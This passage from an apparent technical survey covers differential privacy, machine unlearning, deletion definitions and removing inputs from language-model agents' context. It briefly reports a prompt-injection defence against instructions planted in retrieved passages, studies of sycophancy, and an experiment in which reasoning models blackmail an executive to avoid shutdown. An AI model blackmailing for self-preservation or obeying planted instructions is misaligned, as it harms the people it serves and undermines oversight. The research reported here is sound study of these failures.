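At ε = 0.1 the agent can be right at most 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. At ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and an agent that is right 99% of the time needs an ε of at least 4.6. A better model cannot exceed these limits, because following the report is the influence that a small ε restricts.

In *DP-Fusion*, Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025) protect only marked words within a document, such as names and dates. For each new token, the program calculates one distribution from the full text and one from the text without the marked words. It then mixes the two, giving the full-text distribution as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture within a set distance of the redacted one. They tested this on paraphrases of court judgments, measuring the model's perplexity on the original text, where lower is better. Perplexity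 was 1.03 with the full document and 1.46 with the marked words removed. The private version scored 1.46 at ε = 16 and 1.43 at ε = 66, so it recovered less than a tenth of what redaction had lost.

In practice it also protected the marked words about as well as redaction did. The same attack, which had to pick the hidden words from five candidates, succeeded 63% of the time with a paraphrase of the full document, 28% after redaction, and between 26% and 29% with the private version. The proven bound is far weaker than these results suggest, since e^16 is almost nine million. The guarantee also covers only the words that someone remembered to mark.

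The same method can limit the influence of an untrusted document. Thareja and colleagues planted instructions in one of several retrieved passages and treated each passage as a protected group. Undefended models followed the planted instructions at least 90% of the time, while the protected model never did at the three limits they report. The passages could still inform the answer together, and differential privacy suits this kind of task.

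For the report on trial, however, a small ε on everything the agent does would stop it from judging whether the report is worth the fee. A small ε on the bid alone would meet the terms of the trial only approximately, whereas a planner that never sees the report or anything derived from it achieves ε = 0 without noise.

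## Retraining from scratch as the standard for forgetting

Hiding the market report from the planner doesn't prevent the report from influencing it if the developer trained the language model on that report. Suppose the purchasing agent's model learned from a thousand licensed reports, and one vendor withdraws its licence. Deleting the vendor's files doesn't change the model's weights. The vendor's reports are the *forget set*, the data whose influence must be removed, and the rest of the training data is the *retain set*. Researchers call removing this influence *machine unlearning*, and they usually judge a method by comparing the resulting model with one trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

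A training program repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that batch. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give two reasons why this makes an example's influence hard to trace. Each step starts from the weights that all earlier steps produced, so every step after the model trains on an example depends on that example. The batches are also random, so training twice on the same data gives different weights.

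### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training is random, so retraining on the same data can produce different models, and the standard definition therefore compares distributions. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and Train(D) the random model that results from training on D. An unlearning procedure takes the trained model and F and returns a new model. It is *exact* if, for every D and F, the new model has the same distribution as Train(D without F).

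Removing a person's data from a model doesn't always require retraining. For example, three people contribute the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the trained model is their mean, 5. When the person who gave 9 withdraws, the owner multiplies 5 by 3, subtracts 9 and divides by 2. The result is 3, the same as retraining on 2 and 4 would give. Bourtoule and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for deep neural networks.

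The approximate version allows a small difference between the distributions of the unlearned and retrained models, within the (ε, δ) bound that differential privacy sets for neighbouring datasets. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) notes that other measures of distance are also reasonable, and that we can compare the models' behaviour instead of their weights, but it insists that the baseline always be a model retrained without F.

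Differential privacy limits each record's effect on a model, so a developer who trains with it could ignore a deletion request and still have a model close to the retrained one. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach because the record keeps a small influence, and they hold that forgetting should leave none. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defends it, arguing that if one person has almost no influence on a result, there is almost nothing to remove. The two positions differ most clearly when everyone who contributed data asks for deletion. The retraining standard then requires a model about as useless as one trained on no data, while the private model stays as good as before. Ignoring requests seems easier to justify for one person than for a crowd, whose combined influence may be large.

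### Retraining one shard at a time

Training from scratch on the retain set is exact by definition, but few developers could afford to do it for every request. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which prepares for deletions in advance:

1. Split the data into separate shards and train one model on each, with no exchange of information between them.
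2. Divide each shard into slices. Add the slices to the training one at a time, and save the model's weights before adding each one.
3. To answer a question, ask every model and take a majority vote.
4. To delete a record, find the one model that trained on it, go back to the weights saved before its slice was added, and continue training from there without the record.

With 20 shards, retraining one model takes about a twentieth of the work. If each shard has 50 slices and the record is in the last slice, only the final stage needs repeating, which cuts the work by a further factor of 25.5. Handling a single request is therefore at most 510 times faster than full retraining.

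The measured gains were much smaller, because several requests usually fall in different shards and slices. With this set-up, retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task with a thousand categories of photograph, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. Accuracy, counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five, fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced this drop to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that other data.

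The vote also has to stay simple. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another model to weight the votes, but that model would need retraining too if someone withdrew data it was trained on.

SISA guarantees that, after a record is deleted, the group of models has the same distribution as a group trained in the same way without the record. The guarantee does not extend to matching the single, probably better model that the developer could have trained on all the remaining data at once. Splitting the data is a serious drawback for language models, which depend on very large amounts of text.

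### What the comparison world holds fixed

Bourtoule and colleagues specify that retraining should keep the same hyperparameters (settings such as the number of passes through the data). But developers usually choose these settings by trying several and keeping the one that works best, so the choice can depend on the forget set. Suppose setting A beat setting B only because the vendor's reports were in the data. A model retrained with setting A would not be trained on the reports, but they would still influence it through the choice of setting. To remove this influence, we would have to include the search for settings in Train, and one deletion could then require many training runs.

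Filtering can cause the opposite error. Suppose the developer's software removes near-duplicates, and it dropped a newspaper article because the article repeated the vendor's forecast. Without the vendor's reports, the software would have kept the article. If the developer now retrains on the filtered data minus those reports, the training data contains neither copy of the forecast, so the model lacks information it would have had if the vendor had never taken part.

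Data from other people is harder to deal with. Suppose an analyst asked the model about aluminium, received an answer based on the vendor's report and published it in a newsletter, which the developer then added to the training data. Without the report, the newsletter would have been different. Two definitions from cryptography differ on whether the newsletter should stay in the training data. Both involve a data collector, a person named Alice who later asks for deletion, and everyone else.

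Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, proposed the definition now often called *deletion-as-compliance*. It requires the collector's memory after the deletion and everything other people have seen to have nearly the same joint distribution as if Alice had never contacted the collector. This is very strict, because it forbids the collector from revealing Alice's data to anyone even before she asks for deletion. In our example, the developer broke the rule as soon as the analyst received an answer that depended noticeably on the report.

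The definition still fails for some things users might do. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, a collector uses a secret code to turn each user's name into a pseudonym. A user registers, opens a second account under that pseudonym, and then deletes the first account. The collector can still decode the pseudonym and recover the deleted name. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the user passes nothing to other people and asks the collector to delete everything she sent.

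Cohen, Smith and colleagues object that a public noticeboard could never satisfy deletion-as-compliance. Once Bob has read Alice's post, what he has seen differs from what he would have seen without her. Their alternative, *deletion-as-control*, lets the collector use and share her data freely until she asks for deletion. It works as follows:

1. Run the real system, and record every message that other people send to the collector.
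2. Run the same collector again without Alice, and replay those messages unchanged.
3. Check whether the second run could plausibly have left the collector with the same memory. Formally, some set of random choices must lead to that memory in the second run, and those choices must have nearly the same distribution as the collector's real ones.

If Bob copied Alice's post onto the noticeboard, his copy also appears in the second run, even though he would have had nothing to copy without her post. The analyst's newsletter can stay in the training data for the same reason. But the developer's own tuning and filtering belong to the collector, so the second run repeats them without the vendor's reports.

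An example from Cohen, Smith and colleagues shows how little the third step can require. In a one-bit version, a collector stores a random bit and flips it whenever someone sends a 1. If the bit starts at 1 and Alice sends a 1, the stored bit becomes 0. It would also be 0 if it had started at 0 and Alice had sent nothing. Both starting values are equally likely, so the collector satisfies the definition exactly, even though it ignores her deletion request. It would fail if it also kept a copy of the starting bit, just as the agent with the coin toss failed when the observer could see the toss.

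In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) proposed a weaker definition of deletion so that it wouldn't also require privacy. The table compares all three definitions.

| Definition | The collector's memory after deletion | What other people have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion-as-compliance | Must match a world without Alice | Must match the same world |
| Deletion-as-control | Must match a world without Alice where other people send the same messages | No requirement |
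| Godin and Lamontagne | Must contain nothing about Alice that others have not already seen | No requirement |

Cohen, Smith and colleagues criticise the weakest definition because it would let a noticeboard keep every deleted post that someone had already read. Deletion-as-control seems closest to what a vendor could reasonably expect after licensing its reports, since the developer may use them until the licence ends. Deletion-as-compliance suits private file storage, where nobody else should ever learn anything about the files.

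### Removing examples is not removing knowledge

If twenty other reports forecast the same shortage, a model retrained without this vendor's report will probably still forecast it and bid accordingly. This is the overdetermined case again, and the result counts as a success under the retrain standard.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the word "unlearning" covers two aims. *Untraining* removes the effect of training on particular examples, called the forget set, so its target is a model trained without them. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent, so its target is a model trained without any example of it, including examples outside the forget set. In their illustration, a model recognises shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a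 star. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it learned from many other circles, but it gets the star wrong because stars were rare. After unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars.

Untraining removes only the effect of training on the examples themselves. For one example, this effect is the probability that the model predicts the example's given label after training on it, minus the same probability after training without it. If someone labelled a photograph of a cat as a chair, a model trained on the photograph may repeat the label, but a model trained without it almost certainly won't, so the difference is large. For a typical cat photograph with the right label, the difference is close to zero.

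*Position* argues for the same distinction but uses the words differently. Yoon and colleagues want to keep "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and to use terms such as "suppression" or "editing" for attempts to remove facts and behaviours. This is partly because a developer can list the documents to be deleted, but has to decide where the topic ends when asked to "forget this person" or "forget dangerous chemistry".

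They also argue that untraining can require more than it seems to. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked solutions to maths problems without permission and must now remove them. A model that refuses to answer those problems could pass a simple test. But if the solutions also improved the model's general mathematical reasoning, that improvement came from the forget set too. Unless the retain set was enough to teach the same skill, a faithful retrain would lack the improvement, so the unlearned model must lose it. In the purchasing example, an agent that can no longer quote the vendor's report may still have learned from it how to interpret warehouse stock levels.

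Yoon and colleagues note that tests of language models often count it as success when a model fails to give the expected answer to a question about the forget set. A model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score, although a retrained model might give a partly correct answer.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, instead fault retraining itself. They built datasets in which altered or paraphrased copies of certain examples stayed in the retain set, and report that the examples' influence often survived, even in image models retrained from scratch. This is a problem for someone who wants the information gone. But their measure of influence, mutual information, detects association whether or not it is causal. They also made the copies from the originals, so without the originals the copies wouldn't exist. The result therefore shows less about retraining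 than about the choice of forget set, which should probably have included the copies.

A retrained model can hold useful information about a category absent from its training data. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and removed one category. A model retrained without that category never classified its photographs correctly, since no training example had that label. But when Gao and colleagues fitted a simple new classifier to the retrained model's internal features, it recognised the missing category 77% of the time, compared with 94% using the original model's features.

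The retrained figure is the right comparison for other methods. One method, which trains the model on random labels for the unwanted category, also reduced the model's accuracy on that category to zero, but the new classifier recovered 92%, so the features had hardly changed. However, high recovery doesn't by itself show that a model still carries the influence of deleted data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the features of a retrained model gave 85% on one missing category, while those of the original model gave 75%.

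### Why the final model can't prove what it learned from

One test based on the retrain standard is to train a model without the forget set and check whether the developer's model is close to it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this test proves nothing about which data the developer used, because different datasets can produce the same model.

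Inspecting a model can't always show whether a contribution was removed, because different training data can produce the same model. For example, if a model is simply the mean of its training data, 2, 4 and 9 give a model of 5, but so do 4, 5 and 6. If the contributor of the 9 withdraws, the owner can leave the model at 5 and say that it came from 4, 5 and 6, and someone who sees only the 5 can't tell whether that is true.

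The same trick works at each step of training a neural network, because the gradient for a batch is an average over its examples. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The developer keeps a log of the model's weights at each step and the batch used to compute the next weights. To forge a deletion, the developer replaces every batch that contains a deleted example with another batch whose average gradient is almost the same, and leaves the recorded weights unchanged. An inspector who recalculates each step will get nearly the recorded result, and has to allow for small differences anyway because different computers round numbers differently. The new log describes a training run without the deleted data that never happened. Thudi and colleagues forged steps on standard models and datasets by sampling many batches at random and keeping the closest match.

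They conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the procedure that produced a model's weights. A developer can show that it ran a suitable procedure if an outsider can inspect that procedure, but it can't use the weights or an ordinary log to show that the deleted data didn't influence the weights.

This is a strong objection to testing one model for closeness, but a weaker one to the exact definition. Bourtoule and colleagues had already noted that models trained on different data can have the same weights, and their definition compares the distributions that a fixed training procedure produces. If the procedure is to take the mean of all the retained numbers, and those are 2 and 4, it can only produce 3. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could also choose batches with unusual probabilities, so that the distribution of logs matches the original. But that would change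 the procedure, which the definition holds fixed. An inspector would still have to find out which procedure the developer actually used.

Forging may also be harder than it first appeared. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculate what share of possible data points could replace a given one. If the gradients must match to within ε (here a small tolerance), the share shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is the number of directions in which changing the point hardly affects the gradient. For ε = 0.01 and d − r = 100, this factor is 10^−100. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests. The paper also cites two earlier studies with similar conclusions. In one, rounding errors grew during training until an exact forgery was unrealistic. In the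 other, forged batches usually caused larger errors than the normal randomness of training.

These results help an auditor who has the full log, but they don't make the final model better evidence. They also treat data points as continuous, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, and large text collections contain exact copies. Replacing one copy of a report with another changes no gradient. The alternative is to prove that the procedure itself ran correctly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes doing so with zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a claim about a calculation without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two known ways of forging.

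### When the order of training matters

Large language models usually go through several stages of training, each with its own data, such as general text, then instructions, then maths. Going back to the retain set takes a lot of computation, so most practical methods for these models are *local*: they use only the model and its gradients on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that increases the error on the forget set, the opposite of ordinary training.

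Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that such methods can't reliably reach the retrain standard. Their version of the standard, *retrain equivalence*, requires the squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions, averaged over a test set, to be no more than a chosen tolerance.

The theorem concerns linear regression with many more weights than it needs. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, which leaves them with slightly different weights. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. From some step onwards, the average squared distance between their predictions after t steps is at least a positive constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), so it grows at least exponentially. The positive number ρ depends on the forget set and the step size.

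A model with one weight, w, shows how this happens. Suppose the forget set has a single example with input 1 and correct output y, so the squared error is (w − y)². With a step size of 0.05, gradient ascent adds 0.1 × (w − y) to w at each step. If two models start with different weights, the gap between the weights grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, because y cancels when we subtract one update from the other. A gap of 0.1 becomes about 11.7 after 50 steps. Once two models are far enough apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

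A critic could reply that models trained in different orders shouldn't have to match after unlearning, because retraining in a different order could also give a different result. The experiments on language models avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues gave each model four stages of extra training: following instructions, facts about invented authors, maths problems, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal data was the forget set, and only the position of the refusal stage varied, which gave four orders. Removing that stage leaves the other three in the same order, so all four versions have the same target.

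They tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and three local methods. The four versions of each model diverged within a few steps. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the loss of accuracy after unlearning differed by over 20% between orders. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusal stage had come last. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when that stage came first and by 2.9 when it came last.

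In a smaller experiment, training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. Each of 40 unsafe requests had two differently worded answers that complied and one that refused. Yu and colleagues trained a model on all three kinds of answer in six orders, then applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant wordings. In two orders, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely, so the model could still comply using the other wording.

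The results show that a local method can't match a retrained model from every starting point, but not how far any particular model misses. Yu and colleagues didn't measure which order ended up closest to a retrained model. The exponential bound is proved only for linear regression, and the evidence for language models is experimental.

The result leaves three kinds of method untouched:

- methods that use the retain set, including full retraining
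- methods that change the original training to make later deletion possible, such as SISA
- certified methods, which give a formal guarantee but need more access to the model or data, or stronger assumptions about them.

Yu and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off among three goals: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and matching a retrained model. For a model trained in stages, a method can achieve at most two of them.

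### Deletions that expose other people

Even perfect retraining can harm people who never asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median. Suppose a system publishes the median of 2, 4 and 9, which is 4. The person who gave 9 withdraws, and the system retrains on 2 and 4. If it uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of entries is even, it now publishes 2, the private entry of someone who didn't ask for deletion.

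Researchers already knew that a deletion can reveal the data of the person who requests it. Anyone who sees the mean fall from 5 to 3 and knows that the number of people fell from three to two can calculate that the deleted number was 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues accept this risk because people can consider it before they request a deletion, but the person who gave 2 didn't have that choice.

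One could object that a median always reveals somebody's entry, so the fault lies with the median. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task that is safe to perform once but becomes unsafe when the system has to support deletions. Their first example works roughly like this:

1. Each record is a whole number from 1 to n. The task is to estimate how many of these numbers occur with a frequency that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record hardly affects this total, so a single noisy answer can be differentially private.
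2. In the secret part of the data, each number occurs once or not at all. The attacker has added many copies of every number, always a multiple of three.
3. To find out how many of the numbers 5, 8 and 12 are in the secret data, the attacker deletes two copies of each. A frequency that was a multiple of three now leaves a remainder of 1. If the secret data adds one more, the remainder is 2. The remainders for all other numbers are still 0 or 1, so the system's new answer is the count that the attacker wanted.
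4. Deleting a third copy of each number restores the original remainders, and the attacker can ask about another group.

After about n such questions, the attacker can reconstruct almost all the secret data unless the answers contain large errors. This version of the attack needs far more fake records than secret ones. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues redesigned the task so that the number of fake records needs to grow only very slowly with the size of the dataset. Any system that answers correctly after each deletion is vulnerable, whatever algorithm it uses.

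The theorem shows that meeting the retrain standard does not guarantee privacy for people whose records remain in the training data. However, the task is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary language models leak in this way. The version with the fewest fake records uses a larger δ than is usual in differential privacy, and a smaller δ would require the attacker to control more records.

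Deletion-as-control doesn't prevent the attack, because it doesn't limit what other people learn from the sequence of answers. A system that retrains perfectly can satisfy it by storing only the current dataset, which is the same after the deletion as it would have been without the deleted person. Deletion-as-compliance does limit what other people learn, and perfect retraining doesn't satisfy it. But it also rules out publishing exact sums, because each sum shows other people the effect of everyone who has contributed.

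Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition between the two. A system is *undeleted-safe* if someone who has only its first output and the deleted records could reproduce everything it publishes later, either exactly or as a random imitation with nearly the same distribution. The mean passes if the number of people is known, because anyone can then work out the new mean of 3 from the old mean of 5 and the deleted 9. The median fails because nobody could work out the new median of 2 from the old median of 4 and the deleted 9. The definition treats any private information the first output may reveal as a separate problem.

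This requirement can conflict with the retrain standard when a developer publishes a language model's weights. Gradient ascent is then undeleted-safe, because anyone with the original weights and the forget set could run it. But relying only on those two inputs makes it a local method, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that local methods can't reliably match a retrained model. A method that also uses the retain set can match it, but the new weights may reveal something about the retained data that the original weights did not.

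## Removing an input from the context

When a language model reads a market report only in its context, the report doesn't change the model's weights. The developer can therefore get an answer free of the report without retraining, by running the same model on a context that leaves the report out, which is called context removal.

### When a fresh call is enough

Write P(· | c) for the model's output distribution given a context c, and let c₀ be a context assembled without the input X. Context removal requires the output Y to be a draw from P(· | c₀). If neither the model nor c₀ depends on the contents of X, this distribution is the same for every possible X, so the call has exact probabilistic noninterference. Three conditions secure this:

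1. The weights are fixed. A provider that trained the model on the conversation in the meantime would break this condition.
2. The call is fresh, so the model starts from c₀ alone and has no memory of earlier calls.
3. c₀ contains nothing that the agent wrote or fetched after reading X, unless it would have been the same anyway.

The purchasing agent can meet all three by saving its context just before it opens the report. It then reads the report, declines to buy it, restores the saved context and works out its bid from there. The `fork` operation of the LLMbda calculus does this. The baseline depends on when the agent saves its context, because anything that arrived earlier, such as the vendor's offer, stays in the context.

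Apart from small numerical effects of other requests on the same hardware, the guarantee is exact.

### Asking a model to ignore what it has read

Telling an agent to disregard an input is simpler than removing it from the context, but the input may still influence the output. Psychologists have found that people misjudge what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when told to set it aside. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* reports the same weakness in two language models.

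Christian and Mazor adapted 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, a promotion or a scholarship. They wrote each scenario for two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts, and added 65 blinded versions that mentioned neither gender nor race. For each prompt, they measured the log odds of "yes" against "no", in units called logits, and compared them with the log odds for the blinded version. They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. The table gives the average size of the difference.

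| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version | 7.25 | 3.81 |

In the last condition, the user asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, and Christian and Mazor supplied a correct redaction as the model's reply. The user then asked the model to imagine it had never seen the original, which was still in the context. The model's answers were further from the blinded answers than with no instruction.

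A gap of 3.85 logits multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, and a gap of 9.24 by about 10,000. When "yes" is already nearly certain, even a large gap barely changes its probability. Moving the log odds from 6 to 15, for example, raises the probability only from 99.8% to almost 100%, a total variation distance of less than 0.003. But asking the models what they would have decided without knowing the input made "yes" much more likely, particularly in scenarios where the blinded model would have answered "no".

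The instructions did help by another measure, because they partly reduced the average advantage that the models gave to some groups. With the redacted version, neither race nor gender had a significant effect on the answers. Swapping one race for another would therefore show an improvement, even though comparing each answer with the blinded one would show the models getting worse. The models may have reacted to the instruction itself by shifting their answers in the same direction for everyone. They also overcorrected in some cases. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction and women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing.

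### Letting a model consult a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30% when they were told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

The models often made mistakes when redacting prompts for the copy. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its prompts. Qwen left such pronouns in 78%, and it stated the gender in 16% and the race in 8%. Sometimes a model left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

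Christian and Mazor wrote the redactions themselves and showed each model its copy's reply, to test what the models do with a good answer. The models mostly followed the reply. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

A second experiment was less encouraging. It used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over washing-up, in which the user was one of the parties. Both models sided heavily with the user by default, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic turned it against the user. When the models saw the verdict of a copy that didn't know which party was the user, GPT-4.1 accepted it in 83% of cases if it favoured the user and 76% if it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. (The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which can't be right if the other two are.)

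Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". That may read too much into a difference of five to seven percentage points, since the bias that shaped the original answer could also affect whether the model accepts the copy's answer, without anything like knowledge on the model's part. Either way, the model that gives the final answer still has X in its context, so only the copy's answer can have the guarantee of context removal. To keep that guarantee, a program has to pass on the copy's answer unchanged, and the redaction has to be done by something other than a model that has X in its context. Otherwise, a purchasing agent that has seen the shortage forecast might send its copy the question "What should we bid, given how important it is not to run out?", which could pass the forecast's influence on to the copy.

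GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models, and in these tests they had to answer in a single word, without reasoning first. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models that do reason, asking them to forecast past events as if they knew nothing after a certain date. Even models optimised for reasoning kept an advantage on events they had learned about in training, including when their written reasoning seemed to respect the date. But that knowledge was in the models' weights, so the result doesn't show how well a current model can disregard a document in its context. Christian and Mazor doubt that progress will solve the problem, because a more capable model also has a more complicated self to simulate.

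### What deletion leaves behind

An agent has often already read an input when it finds out that the input should not be kept. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer temporary chats that stay out of memory, but Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?* that the user has to choose one before the conversation starts. After that, the only option is to delete the input and whatever came from it.

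*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) defines which of a model's replies came from a given message. A message *taints* a reply if the message, or another reply it tainted, was in the context when the model wrote that reply. Deleting a message then means also deleting every reply it tainted. In one of the paper's test conversations, the model's context held only the last five messages. A user's statement that they lived in Paris had dropped out of the context by the eighth message, but the eighth message still reflected it. The model had written the fourth message with the statement in context, and the fourth message was still in context when it wrote the eighth.

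Commercial assistants did not delete information completely when Ohrimenko tested them. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but later mentioned it again because the fact was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting a user's messages left replies that implied what the messages had contained. These single examples don't establish failure rates, but they show how a deletion can leave behind the information or content derived from it.

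Suppose the agent reads the market report on Monday morning, declines it, and deletes its text that evening. Several kinds of content derived from the report could remain.

By the evening, the software may have condensed the morning's conversation into a summary that mentions "a tightening market". Rebuilding the summary without the report requires a record of what went into the summary. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that systems that condense their memories this way have often destroyed that record.

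An agent's plans can still reflect an input after it is removed from the context. For example, the agent may have added "send the bid before Thursday" to its to-do list because of a forecast in a report. A search for text resembling the report would miss this item because it doesn't contain the forecast.

**Stored memories.** Many agents use a separate program to extract facts from conversations and store them. The program shows the model old memories when it writes new ones, so new memories can be based on old ones. In a test run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), such a program wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The paper also reports that mem0, a popular program of this kind, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table, so the agent's note that "supply looks tight" could remain there after someone deleted it.

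Removing an input from the context doesn't undo the effects of tool calls the agent made because of it. If the agent asked a second supplier for a quote because of the forecast, the quote is now in its inbox. Ohrimenko's definition doesn't cover this quote, since it traces influence only into the model's own replies and treats messages from outside as independent. The supplier may also have raised its price after noticing the extra interest, and the agent can't reverse that by deleting anything.

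**The length of the gap.** Suppose the agent spends two steps on a report that forecasts a surplus and six on one that forecasts a shortage. If the steps left after removal keep their original numbers or times, a gap of six steps reveals the forecast. Renumbering them hides the gap, but the time spent on the report can still affect the bid, because the public price may have moved while the agent was studying a shortage, and the agent will bid at the new price. The agent could prevent this by sending its bid at a time fixed in advance.

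Taint spreads just as labels do. If every reply has the previous exchange in its context, deleting one message means deleting all the replies after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, limits this spread by showing the model at most five relevant earlier messages for each question and recording which ones it used. Even a perfect deletion of this kind leaves a different history from the one that would have existed without the report, because the agent would have spent Monday on other things. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a stricter proposal by Yao and colleagues, which applies the counterfactual standard to an agent's whole state (memory, summaries, prompts and cache) and replays parts of the agent's history to meet that standard.

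Saleh and colleagues measured how much a deleted message still affects an agent's answers by comparing two agents. One received a secret code, stored a summary and then deleted the message containing the code. The other went through the same steps with a neutral message. When asked directly for the code, the first agent gave it exactly in 68% of 200 cases, and the second never did. The total variation distance between their answers was therefore at least about 0.68 on average.

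The summary in this experiment was a word-for-word copy of the stored messages, so the result mainly confirms that a copy contains the same information as the original. In a second, more informative experiment, the memory no longer contained the full code but held its three parts in separate records, along with a general rule for combining them. Three small models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes. When one part was missing, they never produced a full code but still revealed the other parts in most cases. Deleting and rebuilding everything derived from the original message reduced recovery to zero, but only because the benchmark had a complete record of what each item was derived from.

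Saleh and colleagues also found that a test can miss a leak. With one answer format, their scoring program reported no recoveries for two of the models, although about three-quarters of those models' replies contained the code. Testing whether a secret can be recovered is also narrower than testing for influence.

### Reasoning that returns

Deleting a sentence from an agent's reasoning may achieve little if the agent then writes it again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this with a score they call *resilience*:

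1. Remove a sentence from the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from that point.
2. Look in the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one removed.
3. If the two are similar enough, remove the new sentence and let the model continue again.
4. Count the rounds until the content stays away.

They applied it to four reasoning models in a test scenario where a model manages a company's email, learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of his affair. They took 20 runs per model that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds. Keeping them out altogether barely changed what the models did. The KL divergence was between 0.001 and 0.003, which implies a total variation distance of at most about 0.04. Sentences that made plans were harder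 to remove and affected the models' behavior more. Removing each sentence only once had made all kinds of sentence look about equally important.

The purchasing agent may repeat a deleted thought even when the removal has worked. Suppose someone deletes the report and the agent's remark that supply is tight, and the agent makes the remark again. If it drew the conclusion from the public price, it would have done so without the report, and the remark is harmless. If it drew the conclusion from its own to-do list, the report is still having an effect. Resilience doesn't distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, someone has to rerun the agent from a context that predates the report.

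Macar and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to deleting the report and leaving the notes. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual and not due to any single sentence.

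Reasoning that had reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also have made the model more likely to give that answer. The experiment therefore shows that biased reasoning still affects the answer after the hint is removed, but not how much of that effect came from the hint. In a related test on job applications that varied only the candidate's name, the topics in the model's reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. That figure comes from a regression rather than an intervention. If it is roughly right, deleting the name but keeping the reasoning would leave most of the bias in place.

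### When the decision to delete depends on the report

The agent deletes the report because it read the report and found it wasn't worth the fee. The deletion is therefore an effect of the report, and it can carry information about the report in two ways.

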